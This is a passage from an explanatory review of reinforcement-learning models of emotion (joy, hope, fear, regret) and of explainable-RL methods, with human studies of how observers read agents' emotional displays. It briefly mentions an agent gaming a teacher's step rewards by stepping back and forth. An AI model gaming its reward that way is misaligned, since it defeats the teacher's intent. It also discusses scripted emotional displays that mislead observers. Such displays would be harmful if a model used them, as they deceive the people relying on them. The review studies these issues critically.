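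Computing hope and fear this way requires the agent to have a model of its environment and time to search it. In the 2016 system, a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search simulates a limited number of routes from the current state, concentrating on actions that look promising or that it has seldom tried. The agent doesn't use the search results to choose its actions, so hope and fear don't influence its behaviour in these experiments, although the researchers suggest letting them do so in future.

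One of the three test environments was a small grid in which a taxi delivers a passenger. A correct delivery earns 1 point, but 30% of attempts fail and lose 0.1 points. The agent first completed the task after about 400 steps but showed no hope, because it had seen only success and predicted that delivery was certain. After a delivery failed around step 500, hope appeared each time the taxi approached its destination. The agent showed no hope in two corners of the grid, because they were eight steps from a completed delivery and it could look only seven steps ahead.

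The second environment tested fear. The agent had to walk past a cliff, with a penalty of 1 point for falling, a reward of 0.02 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.001 for every other step. A slippery path ran along the edge, where the agent had a 1% chance of sliding in each of the four directions. An agent that imagined 100 routes, each up to four steps long, detected the cliff from every distance tested. With routes of only two steps, or with only 15 routes, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four squares away. An agent that shows no fear may therefore have found no danger, or it may not have looked far enough.

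Fear also depended on how the agent explored. An agent that acts at random on a fixed share of occasions might walk over the edge, so its fear rose steeply on the last square. An agent using the Boltzmann rule practically never takes an action that bad, but it might step onto the slippery path, and its fear was higher at a distance. Both displays are accurate, since each reflects a risk that the agent's policy creates. Yet someone watching would probably attribute the fear to the cliff alone and not realize that the agent might step off it at random.

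The size of the rewards also caused a problem in early versions, where the agent detected the cliff but feared stepping back more. The formula multiplies the size of a change by its probability, so a 50% chance of a change of −0.01 produces more fear than a 0.1% chance of a change of −1. Moerland and colleagues say the penalty for falling off the cliff was too small compared with the penalty for taking a step. They consider even the final version's ratio of 1,000 to 1 debatable.

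In the third environment, a simplified Pac-Man game, the agent had to reach a pellet without meeting a ghost. The researchers expected hope to rise as the agent approached the pellet. Instead, hope was strongest just before corners, where the agent might step round and still see no ghost. Hope was low beside the pellet because the agent was almost certain of getting it. The researchers count this as evidence that the signals are plausible, since corners are where the agent's prospects might improve. Their explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. An observer who shared their original expectation would mistake the low hope beside the pellet for pessimism.

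Moerland and colleagues left testing on people to later work. Dai (2019), in *Human perception of an adaptive agent's fear simulated based on TDRL Theory*, asked 237 people to evaluate several ways of calculating fear. Calculating it over a long horizon, with 10% of actions assumed to be random, gave plausible results, and Dai concluded that people could understand the simulated fear when the agent expressed it properly. Dai and Broekens (2021) continued this research in *Simulating Fear as Anticipation of Temporal Differences*. Plausibility ratings cannot show whether the assumed share of random actions matches how the agent actually explores.

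### Regret

The theory extends to emotions about the past. Broekens and Dai (2019), in *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, start from the idea that people regret a choice when they realize that a different one would have been better. After a disappointing result, the agent goes back over the actions it took and gives them new values. Regret about an action is then:

regret(a) = (highest new value of any action in that state) − (new value of a)

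Suppose the charger robot values left at 9 and right at 7.29, turns left, and is disappointed. If the value of left drops to 8, regret is zero because left is still the better choice. If the value drops to 5, regret is 7.29 − 5 = 2.29. Other researchers had modelled regret as the whole difference between the expected and actual outcomes, which would make an agent regret a choice even when it was still the better one.

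Broekens and Dai tested the formula in a maze with two arms, one leading to a candy with a reward of 20 and the other to a target with a reward of 30. They trained an agent with Q-learning until it reliably went to the target, then cut the target's reward to 29, 10 or −30. After the agent made one more trip, they recalculated the values of its actions in three ways.

The cut to 29 correctly produced no regret under any method, because the target was still the better choice. For the larger cuts, the three methods placed the regret on different actions. A Q-learning-style update placed it all on the last step before the target. It calculated each earlier step's value from the best action available next, and the alternatives still had their old, high values, so the reduction did not affect the earlier steps. A SARSA-style update, which follows the actions the agent actually took, spread regret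 over the whole trip, including steps after which the agent could still have gone to the candy. Only Monte Carlo evaluation, which simulates every alternative at each step and averages the rewards, placed the most regret on the turn at the split, where a person would place it.

Broekens and Dai see this as evidence that regret depends on imagining what would have happened otherwise, in line with psychological research on regret. They judged which result was plausible themselves, without asking observers. The most plausible regret also came from a calculation that the agent had not used to learn the maze. The agent could therefore display regret about the turn and then take it again, unless it uses the newly calculated values for its next choice.

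### Does the resemblance justify the names?

Jacobs and colleagues judge whether to call a signal "joy" or "fear" by how well it reproduces the way that emotion develops and changes in people and animals. The idea goes back to Jacobs's (2013) master's thesis, *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions*, which simulates an agent collecting rewards in a maze. Two such patterns of change are well known in psychology. *Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a reward or punishment that keeps recurring. *Extinction* is the weakening of a learned response, such as fear of a place, once the expected outcome no longer follows.

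The simulations reproduced both. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, much as infants show pleasure and distress in their first months but fear only at seven or eight months. More randomness in the task made joy and distress more intense. The simulations did not confirm the prediction that lower expectations reduce hope and intensify joy. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker, 2015) developed the work further and related the signals to psychological theories of hope.

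These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them follow from the formulas. If every state value starts at zero and changes only through prediction errors, hope can't come before joy. The factor 1 − P makes emotions about unlikely outcomes more intense by definition. Broekens and Chetouani plot the declining TD error of an agent learning a 100-square maze and point out that this decline is general to learning any fixed task. It would match habituation just as well if the size of the TD error were called "surprise", which the theory doesn't count as an emotion.

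Some independent evidence supports linking joy to the TD error. Dopamine signals correlate with both TD errors and euphoria, and people enjoy a joke less each time they hear it. Broekens mentions this evidence in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* but leaves open whether joy *is* the TD error. He notes that the field has no shared benchmark tasks for testing such claims, and that researchers keep inventing similar tasks under new names without replicating each other's results. He proposes that psychologists and computer scientists design the benchmarks together, and that everyone then accept the results even when they dislike the label.

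A good match over time shows, at best, that the signal behaves like a human emotion. The simulations have no observers, so they can't show whether anyone who saw the joy or fear would learn something true about the agent.

### The case for showing these emotions

Broekens and Chetouani expect a robot's emotional expressions to help the person teaching it, as an infant's expressions help its parents. Future robots will have to learn new tasks in people's homes from users who are not experts, and what a robot does influences how people teach it. But without such expressions, an outsider can't tell whether a robot is exploring or following a bad policy. The teacher needs to correct a clumsy action if the robot believes it is best, but not if the robot knows a better one and is only experimenting.

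Broekens and Chetouani want a method for choosing which emotions to show that works for reinforcement learning in general. They regard appraisals as extra machinery outside the learning process, and a system based on drives needs something like hunger. But every agent that learns values has rewards and TD errors, or can calculate them. Joy and distress would show whether things are going better or worse than the robot predicted, and hope and fear would show what it expects to happen. Users could compare this with their own view of how the robot is doing and decide whether to step in.

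To illustrate, they imagine a new household robot wandering around a bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room. If the robot had looked joyful, the owner would have guessed that it was learning something useful. When the owner pulls it away, it shows distress and then fear. When the owner asks for a drink, it shows hope and leaves the bedroom. The story depends on the robot receiving a curiosity reward for reducing its uncertainty about the room. A robot rewarded only for delivering drinks would have no reason to look joyful while exploring.

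The proposal has an advantage in faithfulness, because the number displayed as joy is the same number that changes the robot's action values. An accurate display is therefore true of the learning process. But the proposal doesn't clearly solve the problem that motivates it. When the partly trained charger robot turns right because it still undervalues the short passage, everything happens as predicted, so the TD error is zero and its face stays neutral. A fully trained robot that turns right as an experiment also has a TD error of zero. The teacher should correct the first robot and leave the second alone, but joy and distress look the same in both.

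Broekens and Chetouani acknowledge several difficulties. Even if the theory is right, its labels may be wrong for communication. Repeated negative errors count as distress, for example, but a user might understand the situation better if the robot looked frustrated. It is also unclear how closely the face should follow the signal. A TD error lasts for one step of learning, whereas a natural expression appears after a delay, holds and then fades. In earlier unpublished work, Broekens rescaled the error before displaying it, so that large rewards did not produce stronger expressions than small ones. Such changes may make a face easier to read, but they also remove information about the robot.

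They are more confident that people will recognize the expressions. They suggest showing distress as sadness and hope as positive surprise. Hope and fear would both have wide eyes, and the mouth would distinguish them. They argue that nobody will confuse fear with surprise, because their theory has no neutral surprise. But users don't know the theory, and may still think a robot with wide eyes is surprised.

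Users may also expect a frightened robot to act on its fear, which a read-out signal cannot make it do. They may expect it to respond to their own emotions too. Broekens and Chetouani suggest that a robot should treat a user's anger as a negative TD error and encouragement as a kind of hope supplied from outside. An angry user might then expect the robot to look guilty to show that it got the message. When a learner keeps failing, some people get frustrated and others offer encouragement. Broekens and Chetouani therefore want all robots to express emotions in one standard way, while each robot learns to interpret its own user.

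They also leave open which benefits to look for and in which tasks. Researchers usually test emotional agents by how well the agents learn, which doesn't measure whether a person understands them. Possible measures include how natural the learning seems, how much control users feel they have, and how willing they are to keep using the robot. These all concern the user's impression of the robot, not whether that impression is correct. A better test of transparency would be to ask users whether the robot was exploring or mistaken, and check their answers against its action values.

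## What a signal can say about a preference between two actions

Hope and fear can show how a robot's prospects look from where it stands, but someone who asks why it took one route and not another wants a comparison. An invented delivery robot shows how different these can be. It has two routes to its customer. On the short route it has a 90% chance of delivering on time, for a reward of 10, and a 10% chance of breaking the parcel on a steep ramp, for a penalty of 20. On the safe route it always arrives late with the parcel intact and earns 6. Ignoring discounting, its action values after training are:

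Q(short) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

Q(safe) = 6

The robot prefers the short route by 1 point, and takes it.

### What each emotion signal shows

Before the robot sets out, its state value is 7, the value of its best action. If a positive state value counts as hope, the robot shows a hope of 7. It would show the same hope if it had only one route, or if the safe route were the one worth 7. An observer can therefore tell that the robot expects to do well, but not which route it will take.

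If hope and fear are instead anticipated prediction errors, a successful delivery has an error of 10 − 7 = 3, and a breakage has an error of −20 − 7 = −27. A robot that displays its largest anticipated error therefore shows intense fear as it sets out on the route it prefers. An observer who sees this fear would wrongly expect the robot to avoid the ramp.

Weighting each error by its probability doesn't solve the problem. Hope becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and fear becomes 0.1 × (−27) = −2.7, so they cancel. This happens because a correctly learned action value is the average of the possible outcomes, and deviations above and below an average balance. Any gamble with two outcomes therefore produces equal hope and fear when they are weighted this way, whether or not the gamble is worth taking.

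On the safe route, the robot gets exactly what it predicted, so the TD error is zero and the robot shows no emotion. The robot therefore looks afraid when it takes the gamble and calm when it avoids it. The fear does carry some information about the choice, but most people would infer the opposite choice from it.

A robot that measures its errors against the state value does a little better. If it tries the safe route as an experiment, it earns 6 instead of the predicted 7 and shows a distress of −1, which is the gap between the two routes. But it shows this only after taking the worse route, and on the preferred route the same signal varies between 3 and −27.

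### Why one number per situation is not enough

Suppose a second robot has the two values swapped, 6 for the short route and 7 for the safe one, so it takes the safe route. Both robots have a state value of 7, so any signal that depends only on the state value is the same for both, although they make opposite choices. A more expressive face or a more complex formula can't help, because taking the maximum discards the information about which action has that value.

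The same argument applies to any formula that treats all actions alike. Zhang and colleagues' "power" signal, the average action value minus the lowest, is 0.5 for both robots. Prasad's "certainty" depends on how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over its actions, so it would also be the same for both robots if they choose by the same rule. Such signals can show how strongly an agent prefers one action over another, but not which action it prefers.

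Some recent tools for analysing trained agents compute signals of this kind. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) defines "goal conduciveness" as how fast the state value has been rising or falling, "incongruity" as the TD error, and "riskiness" as the best action value minus the worst. The first two closely resemble appraisal signals. Each measure gives one number per time step. Riskiness would be 1 for both delivery robots, which is low for a choice that includes a one-in-ten chance of a breakage. This is because riskiness measures how much value the agent would lose by choosing the wrong action, not the danger in either action. These signals are meant to direct a human operator to moments worth attention, and one number per moment may be enough for that. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022)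 applies the same measures to an agent playing a combat game but does not test them on users.

Explaining a choice requires a number for each action, attributed to a particular outcome and measured from a common baseline. Compared with the 6 points available on the safe route, a successful delivery on the short route is 4 points better and a breakage is 26 points worse. The average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 26 = 1, so the robot prefers the short route by 1 point. If the robot instead measures each route's outcomes against that route's own predicted value, the errors average zero on both routes and can't be used to rank them.

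### Splitting a value gap into reasons

The simplest explanation built for this purpose displays the action values. "Short 7, safe 6" shows which action the robot prefers and how strongly. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) points out that such numbers give no insight into the costs and benefits behind the preference. For example, the 7 could stand for a risky delivery or a guaranteed one.

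*Reward decomposition* separates these costs and benefits. Before training, the designer divides the reward into meaningful types. The agent learns a separate action value for each type, adds them up, and chooses the action with the highest total. Researchers first used this method to speed up learning. For the delivery robot, it gives:

| | Delivery | Breakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9 | −2 | 7 |
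| Safe route | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Difference | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The robot takes the short route because it expects to gain 3 points from prompt delivery and lose 2 from breakages. Both numbers are the right size to explain the choice, unlike the fear signal of −27.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that these values are faithful because the agent learns them during training and uses them to decide. They contrast the values with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the output. Researchers compute these maps after training, and the maps may not match what the agent learned. The argument is convincing for the numbers but less so for their labels, which depend on how the designer divided the reward. If the designer had combined delivery and breakage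 under one label, "service", the display would explain almost nothing, even though its values would be just as faithful.

Even a faithful explanation may leave people unsure what to do. The table doesn't help the robot's owner much in deciding whether to repair the ramp, raise the penalty for breakages or leave things alone. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that explanations based on reward may help laypeople but need further steps before people can act on them.

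### Do people understand the reasons?

Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw bars for six types of reward, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw only the game. Afterwards they described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group that saw both explanations did this significantly better than the group that saw only the game (p = .005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars did better than people who had not (p = .0123).

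Participants also predicted each of the agent's 14 moves before seeing the explanation for it. Their accuracy varied greatly from move to move and did not improve with practice in any group. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. At three other moves, participants given both explanations predicted worst and those given none predicted best. Evidently, people can describe an agent's reasons in general without being able to work out its next choice.

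The bars did reveal an error in the agent, because they accurately showed its mistaken predictions. It predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forces, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring, and its values still included the penalties for those attacks after the exploration had stopped. Eight participants noticed that the agent was too pessimistic, and all of them had seen the bars.

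Septon and colleagues found clearer benefits in two studies, with 127 and 159 people after screening. They asked participants which of two things an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them. In the first study, the agents drove a car on a motorway, with rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. In the second, the agents played Pacman. In both studies, participants who saw reward bars identified the agents' priorities significantly more often than those who saw video clips.

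As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, reward decomposition may have suited this task too well, since the bars more or less show the answer. A further weakness of the Pacman study is that the correct answers came partly from the same numbers as the bars. The rewards alone don't reveal what a Pacman agent prefers. An agent with the standard rewards concentrates on ordinary pills, which earn the least, because the maze is full of them. The researchers therefore decided what each agent preferred by watching its play and its action values.

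### Showing the other outcome

A more concrete way to explain a choice is to show what would have happened otherwise. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this by making the agent take its second-best action in a simulation and then follow its normal policy for seven steps. A video shows this alternative beside what the agent did.

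They tested the method with three agents on a similar motorway. In the first study, 115 people saw one type of explanation each and judged which of two rewards an agent cared about more. The average share of correct answers was:

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% |
| Both outcomes | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| Both outcomes and reward bars | 64% |

The video shows the outcome of each action, and the bars add how the agent values it. The improvement was greatest for an agent whose two strongest preferences were easy to confuse because it had to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane.

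In the second study, 49 people used all three of the richer explanations, and the combination again did best, with 63% correct. Yet 53% ranked it last, and one participant found it too confusing. The video of outcomes produced the fewest correct answers, 40%, but 57% ranked it first. Septon and colleagues likewise found that people did better with reward bars than with well-chosen clips but were no more confident or satisfied. Someone choosing an explanation by people's ratings would therefore have picked the video in the second study, and would have had no reason to prefer reward bars to well-chosen clips.

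A video of outcomes can mislead when chance plays a part. A clip of the delivery robot on the short route would usually show a prompt delivery and hide the risk. One time in ten, it would show a broken parcel and make the choice look foolish. Amitai and colleagues also point out that an agent can often undo a single forced action. When they selected moments with a large gap between action values, the car tended to return to its original path, and the two clips looked almost identical. They instead selected moments after which the two paths led to states of very different value.

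Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, adds the element of time. This doctoral thesis proves that an action value can be converted into the reward expected at each future step, and trains agents to output these expectations directly. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the ramp at the second step and the customer at the third, while the safe route takes five steps. The forecasts would be:

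short route: 0, −2, 9

safe route: 0, 0, 0, 0, 6

These add up to 7 and 6 again, but they also show that the danger comes before the delivery. If the robot could break the parcel only at the customer's door, both outcomes would fall on the third step, and the forecast would show a single 7. A forecast by time can therefore merge reasons that reward decomposition keeps separate. In two surveys, people preferred the explanations in Towers to those from the comparison methods, and in the second they were also significantly better at identifying an agent's goal with them.

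### Choosing which moments to show

Nobody can inspect every decision an agent makes, so someone has to select a few. A common method selects them by the gap in value between actions. For motorway driving, Septon and colleagues count a moment as important when the best action is worth much more than the worst. For Pacman, they compare the best action with the second best, because the game offers several redundant actions that the agent ignores. Adding one disastrous action inflates the gap between best and worst, as it inflated the charger robot's power signal, but doesn't change the gap between best and second best.

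Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a wider range of criteria. Their *interestingness elements* are situations that the agent meets very often or very rarely, situations in which its choice of action is very consistent or very varied, and high and low points in its state value. A high point is a state worth at least as much as any that can follow it. They also compute the agent's most likely path from a low point to a high one. They use these elements to select clips from which viewers draw their own conclusions, and don't regard the elements themselves as explanations.

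Sequeira and Gervasio analysed the answers of 77 people who watched clips from the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river to reach lily pads. Three agents with different abilities played the game, and the instructions presented them as human players. No single kind of clip gave a correct picture of all three agents. Viewers who saw only low points or only rare situations tended to think that the agents were equally bad. A mixture of frequent and rare situations worked well overall, but showing one clip of every kind did not, and it left people less confident than any other selection.

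Viewers understood the "fear-water" agent least. Its penalty for dying in the river was 10,000, compared with 200 for the other agents, and its reward for reaching a lily pad was only 5,000. It crossed the road to the river bank but did not jump, so it never completed a level. These rewards made jumping worth far less to it than any other action, but viewers thought that it needed practice everywhere.

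The scoring of this question also worked against viewers who noticed the problem, because it counted the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice. This agent never died in the river because it never went in. An explanation that compared its action values at the river bank would probably have made the difficulty obvious.

### What emotion words add

The explanations built for this purpose can take a lot of effort to understand. When Anderson and colleagues gave one group both reward bars and saliency maps, it ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Emotion words are short and familiar. One participant who had seen the bars used one unprompted, writing that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" on a map full of friendly forts. This summarizes the agent's excessive pessimism well and is much shorter than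 six bars for each of four actions.

That participant had the numbers and chose a word to fit them. None of these studies tested the reverse, where people see only the word and have to work out the agent's preference. For the delivery robot, "fear of breaking the parcel" could refer to any of four numbers:

- −20, the penalty itself
- −27, the anticipated prediction error
- −2.7, that error weighted by its probability
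- −2, the contribution of breakages to the value of the short route

A robot with decomposed rewards chooses by a sum, and only the last is a term in that sum. The word also leaves out the 3 points on the other side. The frog stays out of the river because the penalty outweighs everything else, but the delivery robot's penalty is not large enough to keep it from driving up the ramp. Someone who knew only that both were afraid would predict the frog's behaviour correctly and the robot's wrongly.

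A designer could keep the emotion words but attach them to the differences between the actions. The robot would then show a hope of 3 about delivering on time and a fear of 2 about breaking the parcel. Because these differences add up to the value gap, an agent taking the action it values most would never show more fear than hope. If the robot tried the safe route as an experiment, the signs would reverse, and it would show a fear of 3 about being late and a hope of 2 about not breaking the parcel. The words would fit less well then, since people might sooner call that hope relief.

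The robot might explain its choice by saying, "I'm worried about breaking the parcel, but arriving on time is worth the risk." This matches how it chose, provided that "worried" stands for the 2 points. But nearly all of the explanation lies in the comparison between the risk and arriving on time, and "I might break the parcel, but arriving on time is worth the risk" would explain the choice just as well.

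## How people read learning agents, emotional displays and emotional explanations

People form ideas about what a robot wants and knows as soon as they start watching it, before it uses facial expressions or words. Whether an emotional display helps them depends partly on what they would have worked out without it.

### What observers infer from behaviour alone

Most earlier research inferred what teachers think from how they teach. But teaching also changes the agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to isolate what the teacher understood. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to watch an agent learn and imagine being its teacher, but not to intervene.

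They began by interviewing nine people, five of whom had some experience with reinforcement learning. Participants watched videos of a Q-learning agent finding its way across a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and described its learning aloud. The researchers extracted 264 statements and found four common themes: the agent's goals (23 statements), its knowledge (36), its decision making (50) and how it learned (18). The other 52% of statements included descriptions of the scene and general remarks about progress. Participants mentioned feelings too rarely for these to form a theme, even though the agent looked like an elf and one question asked what was going on in its "brain".

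The second study involved 34 people and two service robots. One robot cleaned a room laid out as a grid, collecting dirt and heading for the exit without breaking any vases. It learned by Q-learning, like the agent on the lake. The other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it, and it learned with neural networks. Participants watched clips from early, middle and late in each robot's training. They gave 816 answers, which the researchers split into 1,105 statements:

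| Theme | What people described, with the number of mentions |
|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task (276), doing it well, for example quickly or safely (55), learning about the surroundings (13), no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | The surroundings (89), the aims of the task (86), how to carry it out (78), lack of knowledge (43) |
| Decision making | By expected outcome (90), by past experience (65), at random or by trial and error (49), no decisions (28) |
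| Learning | From feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27), no learning (12) |

The large number for completing the task is unsurprising, because the researchers had told participants each robot's objectives and rewards. The questionnaire also named each theme in its questions, so it can't show that people would use these four categories unprompted. That evidence comes from the nine interviews.

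People judged the robots' progress well. After each clip, they estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose steadily and closely followed the rewards the robots were earning. Participants rated the cleaning robot ahead early on and the arm ahead later, which matched the rewards. Expecting improvement because they knew they were watching training wouldn't explain that change.

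Observers were less reliable about goals. One observer of the frozen lake thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Such an agent avoids holes because falling into one ends the attempt without a reward. In the second study, someone thought the arm wanted to place the box safely for the patient. The arm's reward depended on distances and on delivering the box, and the patient existed only in the researchers' description of the task. This kind of mistake may be harmless during the robot's usual task. But someone who believes the arm cares about safety might expect it to slow down when a hand is in the way, and nothing in its reward would make it do so.

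Participants' ideas about how the robots chose and learned were partly right. The category "by expected outcome" is a fair description of an agent that compares action values. But some people in this category imagined the cleaning robot calculating a path, and one participant thought it had divided the room into four quadrants. A simple Q-learning agent does neither, because it only stores a number for each action on each square and has no map of the room.

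Hilpert and colleagues did not compare people's statements with the robots' action values or policies, but they suggest that future studies do so. They also recommend checking whether independent coders would classify the statements the same way. Their data on observers later contributed to an appraisal signal called Insight.

Mistaken ideas about learning can make people worse teachers. Hilpert and colleagues cite experiments in which teachers used rewards to communicate, like a nod to a pupil, while the agent was optimizing for total reward. The teachers kept doing this even when it hindered the agent's learning. An agent rewarded for every step towards a goal, for example, may learn to step back and forth to collect more reward.

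Feedback can correct some of these misunderstandings without using emotion. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of tokens, and wrote down what they meant to teach. In one example, a teacher wants to show "different shapes and colors" but picks two circles and a square, so the robot learns only that the colours must differ. A language model compared each teacher's stated intention with what the robot had learned. Feedback based on this comparison improved teaching more than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback, and improved people's understanding of how the robot learned. A robot that shows joy when things go better than predicted gives its teacher something closer to performance feedback.

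### Reading goals from an emotion

An observer who sees an emotion can run the appraisal backwards. *Reverse appraisal* is this inference from a displayed emotion to the beliefs and goals behind it:

appraisal: event + mental state → emotion

reverse appraisal: event + emotion → mental state

If a train stops between stations and a woman on board looks anxious, for example, another passenger can infer that she needs to be somewhere. If she looks relieved instead, the passenger might conclude that she was dreading an appointment.

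*Reverse appraisal* (De Melo, Gratch and colleagues, 2012) studied this inference in a social dilemma. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) then tested it in five experiments, all using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. When the game is repeated, each player therefore needs to guess what the other intends.

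In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against Ethan, a computer character with an animated face. One version of Ethan showed joy after both players cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant by defecting while the participant cooperated. The other version showed joy after exploiting the participant and regret after both players cooperated. Participants cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first version and 23.8% with the second. Both versions used the same expressions, so the difference came from when Ethan showed them.

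The fourth experiment measured what people inferred from each emotion. The researchers asked 1,256 people online to imagine one round of the game, showed them Ethan's reaction to the outcome, and asked how he saw that outcome. People took joy to mean that the outcome suited his goals, and sadness to mean that it did not. They took anger to mean that he was displeased and blamed the participant, and regret to mean that he was displeased and blamed himself. These are the appraisals that psychologists associate with the four emotions.

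Participants also rated how likely Ethan was to cooperate next. The emotion had no significant overall effect on these ratings, but its effect varied significantly with the outcome. A smile raised expectations of cooperation after both players had cooperated and lowered them after both had defected. A robot's smile might be just as ambiguous to someone who did not see what led to it.

### Did the inferred appraisals carry the effect?

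People might also respond to a face without inferring anything from it. They could catch the other player's mood, for example, and cooperate because they feel happier. De Melo and colleagues looked for evidence that inferred appraisals were responsible by replacing the face with words. In the second experiment, 926 people saw Ethan's face, read a sentence giving the matching appraisal, saw both, or saw neither. For joy the sentence was "I like this outcome", and for regret it was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". They then rated how likely he was to cooperate next, from 1 to 7:

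| Situation | Face | Sentence | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after both cooperated | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Regret after both cooperated | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| Joy after Ethan exploited the participant | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| Regret after Ethan exploited the participant | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 | 3.21 |

The sentence affected expectations about as much as the face, and showing both added little. The exception was joy after exploitation, which had no effect in either form. People may already have learned all they needed to know from Ethan's defection, or their expectations may have been too low to fall further.

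The third experiment studied actual decisions. After seeing Ethan's face and before choosing their next move, 145 students rated how he saw the outcome. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. After both players cooperated, joy and regret influenced the next move by affecting how well the outcome seemed to suit Ethan. After he exploited the participant, regret influenced the next move by affecting how much he seemed to blame himself. The questions may have contributed to this result, since people who have just rated Ethan's view of the outcome are more likely to think about it when they choose.

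The same method gave similar results in the fourth experiment. For example, when Ethan was angry because the participant had exploited him, the inferred appraisals lowered expected cooperation by an estimated 0.84 points on the seven-point scale. About two thirds of this decrease came from the participant's belief that Ethan blamed them.

Mediation analysis can't establish cause and effect by itself, so the fifth experiment tested the link directly. The researchers gave 426 people only the appraisals, as text beside a neutral face, and expectations of cooperation followed much the same pattern as with emotional faces. The fourth experiment had shown that faces change the appraisals people infer, and the fifth showed that appraisals change what people expect. Together they are good evidence for reverse appraisal, although the fifth had about 20 people per condition and could have missed moderate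 differences between text and faces.

De Melo and colleagues argue that their results rule out mood contagion in cases where inferred appraisals fully account for the effect. This claim is probably too strong, because they did not measure participants' own emotions. They accept that contagion may matter more elsewhere, such as between teammates.

*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025) gives a mathematical model of how people combine another player's choices and expressions to estimate how that player weighs their own gains against other people's.

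### The inference works equally well on a false display

In the first experiment, both versions of Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. Ethan had no goals. The researchers scripted his facial expressions separately, and these did not influence his choices. A participant who saw regret after mutual cooperation would reasonably conclude that Ethan was about to defect, but he would defect only after the participant did.

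People who saw the competitive face therefore inferred an intention that didn't exist, and probably earned fewer points as a result. Against a player who copies every move, cooperating for most of the game earns more points than defecting. The cooperative face encouraged people to cooperate, so it was useful, but it was no more faithful than the competitive one. People read true and false displays the same way, because they base their inference on the event and the expression, and a designer can choose the expression freely.

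Even an accurate display can lead to a false conclusion if the designer and the observer mean different things by an emotion. People took Ethan's joy to mean that an outcome suited his goals. If joy instead signals a positive TD error, the fully trained charger robot reaches its charger with a neutral face. An observer who reads joy the way people read Ethan's may conclude that the robot doesn't care about the charger, although reaching it is the robot's only goal. The same observer would read the joy correctly early in training, when reaching the charger still produces a positive TD error.

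The experiments also leave out much of what a robot would need to communicate. They measured only whether an outcome suited Ethan's goals and whom he blamed for it. De Melo and colleagues note that hope and fear also depend on certainty and expectations, which they did not study. Their participants knew the rules and payoffs of the game, so they only had to infer Ethan's attitude. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what it gains from an event. If the robot looks joyful in the short passage, an observer using reverse appraisal could infer that something there is good for it, but not whether that is the charger ahead or the window on the way. Other researchers have tested robots that express their TD errors to people.

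### Emotion words in an agent's explanations

A sentence can name the agent's goal, which a facial expression does not specify. *Self-explanations of a cognitive agent by citing goals and emotions* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) presents a belief-desire-intention agent that does this. Such an agent stores its beliefs and goals as explicit statements and chooses its actions by reasoning from them.

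Simulated emotion has three possible uses in an agent's explanations. Suppose a robot that helps a child manage diabetes wants the child's blood sugar to be at a safe level and believes that it may be too low. Under the belief-desire theory of emotion, this combination produces fear. The fear may itself need explaining, as when the child asks why the robot looks worried. It can also help the agent decide what to mention, because the agent may hold hundreds of beliefs and the fear identifies the one that matters now. Finally, it provides vocabulary, since the robot can say that it suggested a measurement because it was worried.

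Kaptein's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, describes a framework that computes these emotions automatically whenever an agent's beliefs and desires change. The framework covers seven emotions and leaves out social ones such as anger and gratitude. The emotions don't influence the agent's decisions unless a programmer adds a way for them to do so. They could still indicate the true reasons for an action, because the beliefs and desires that produce them also guide what the agent does.

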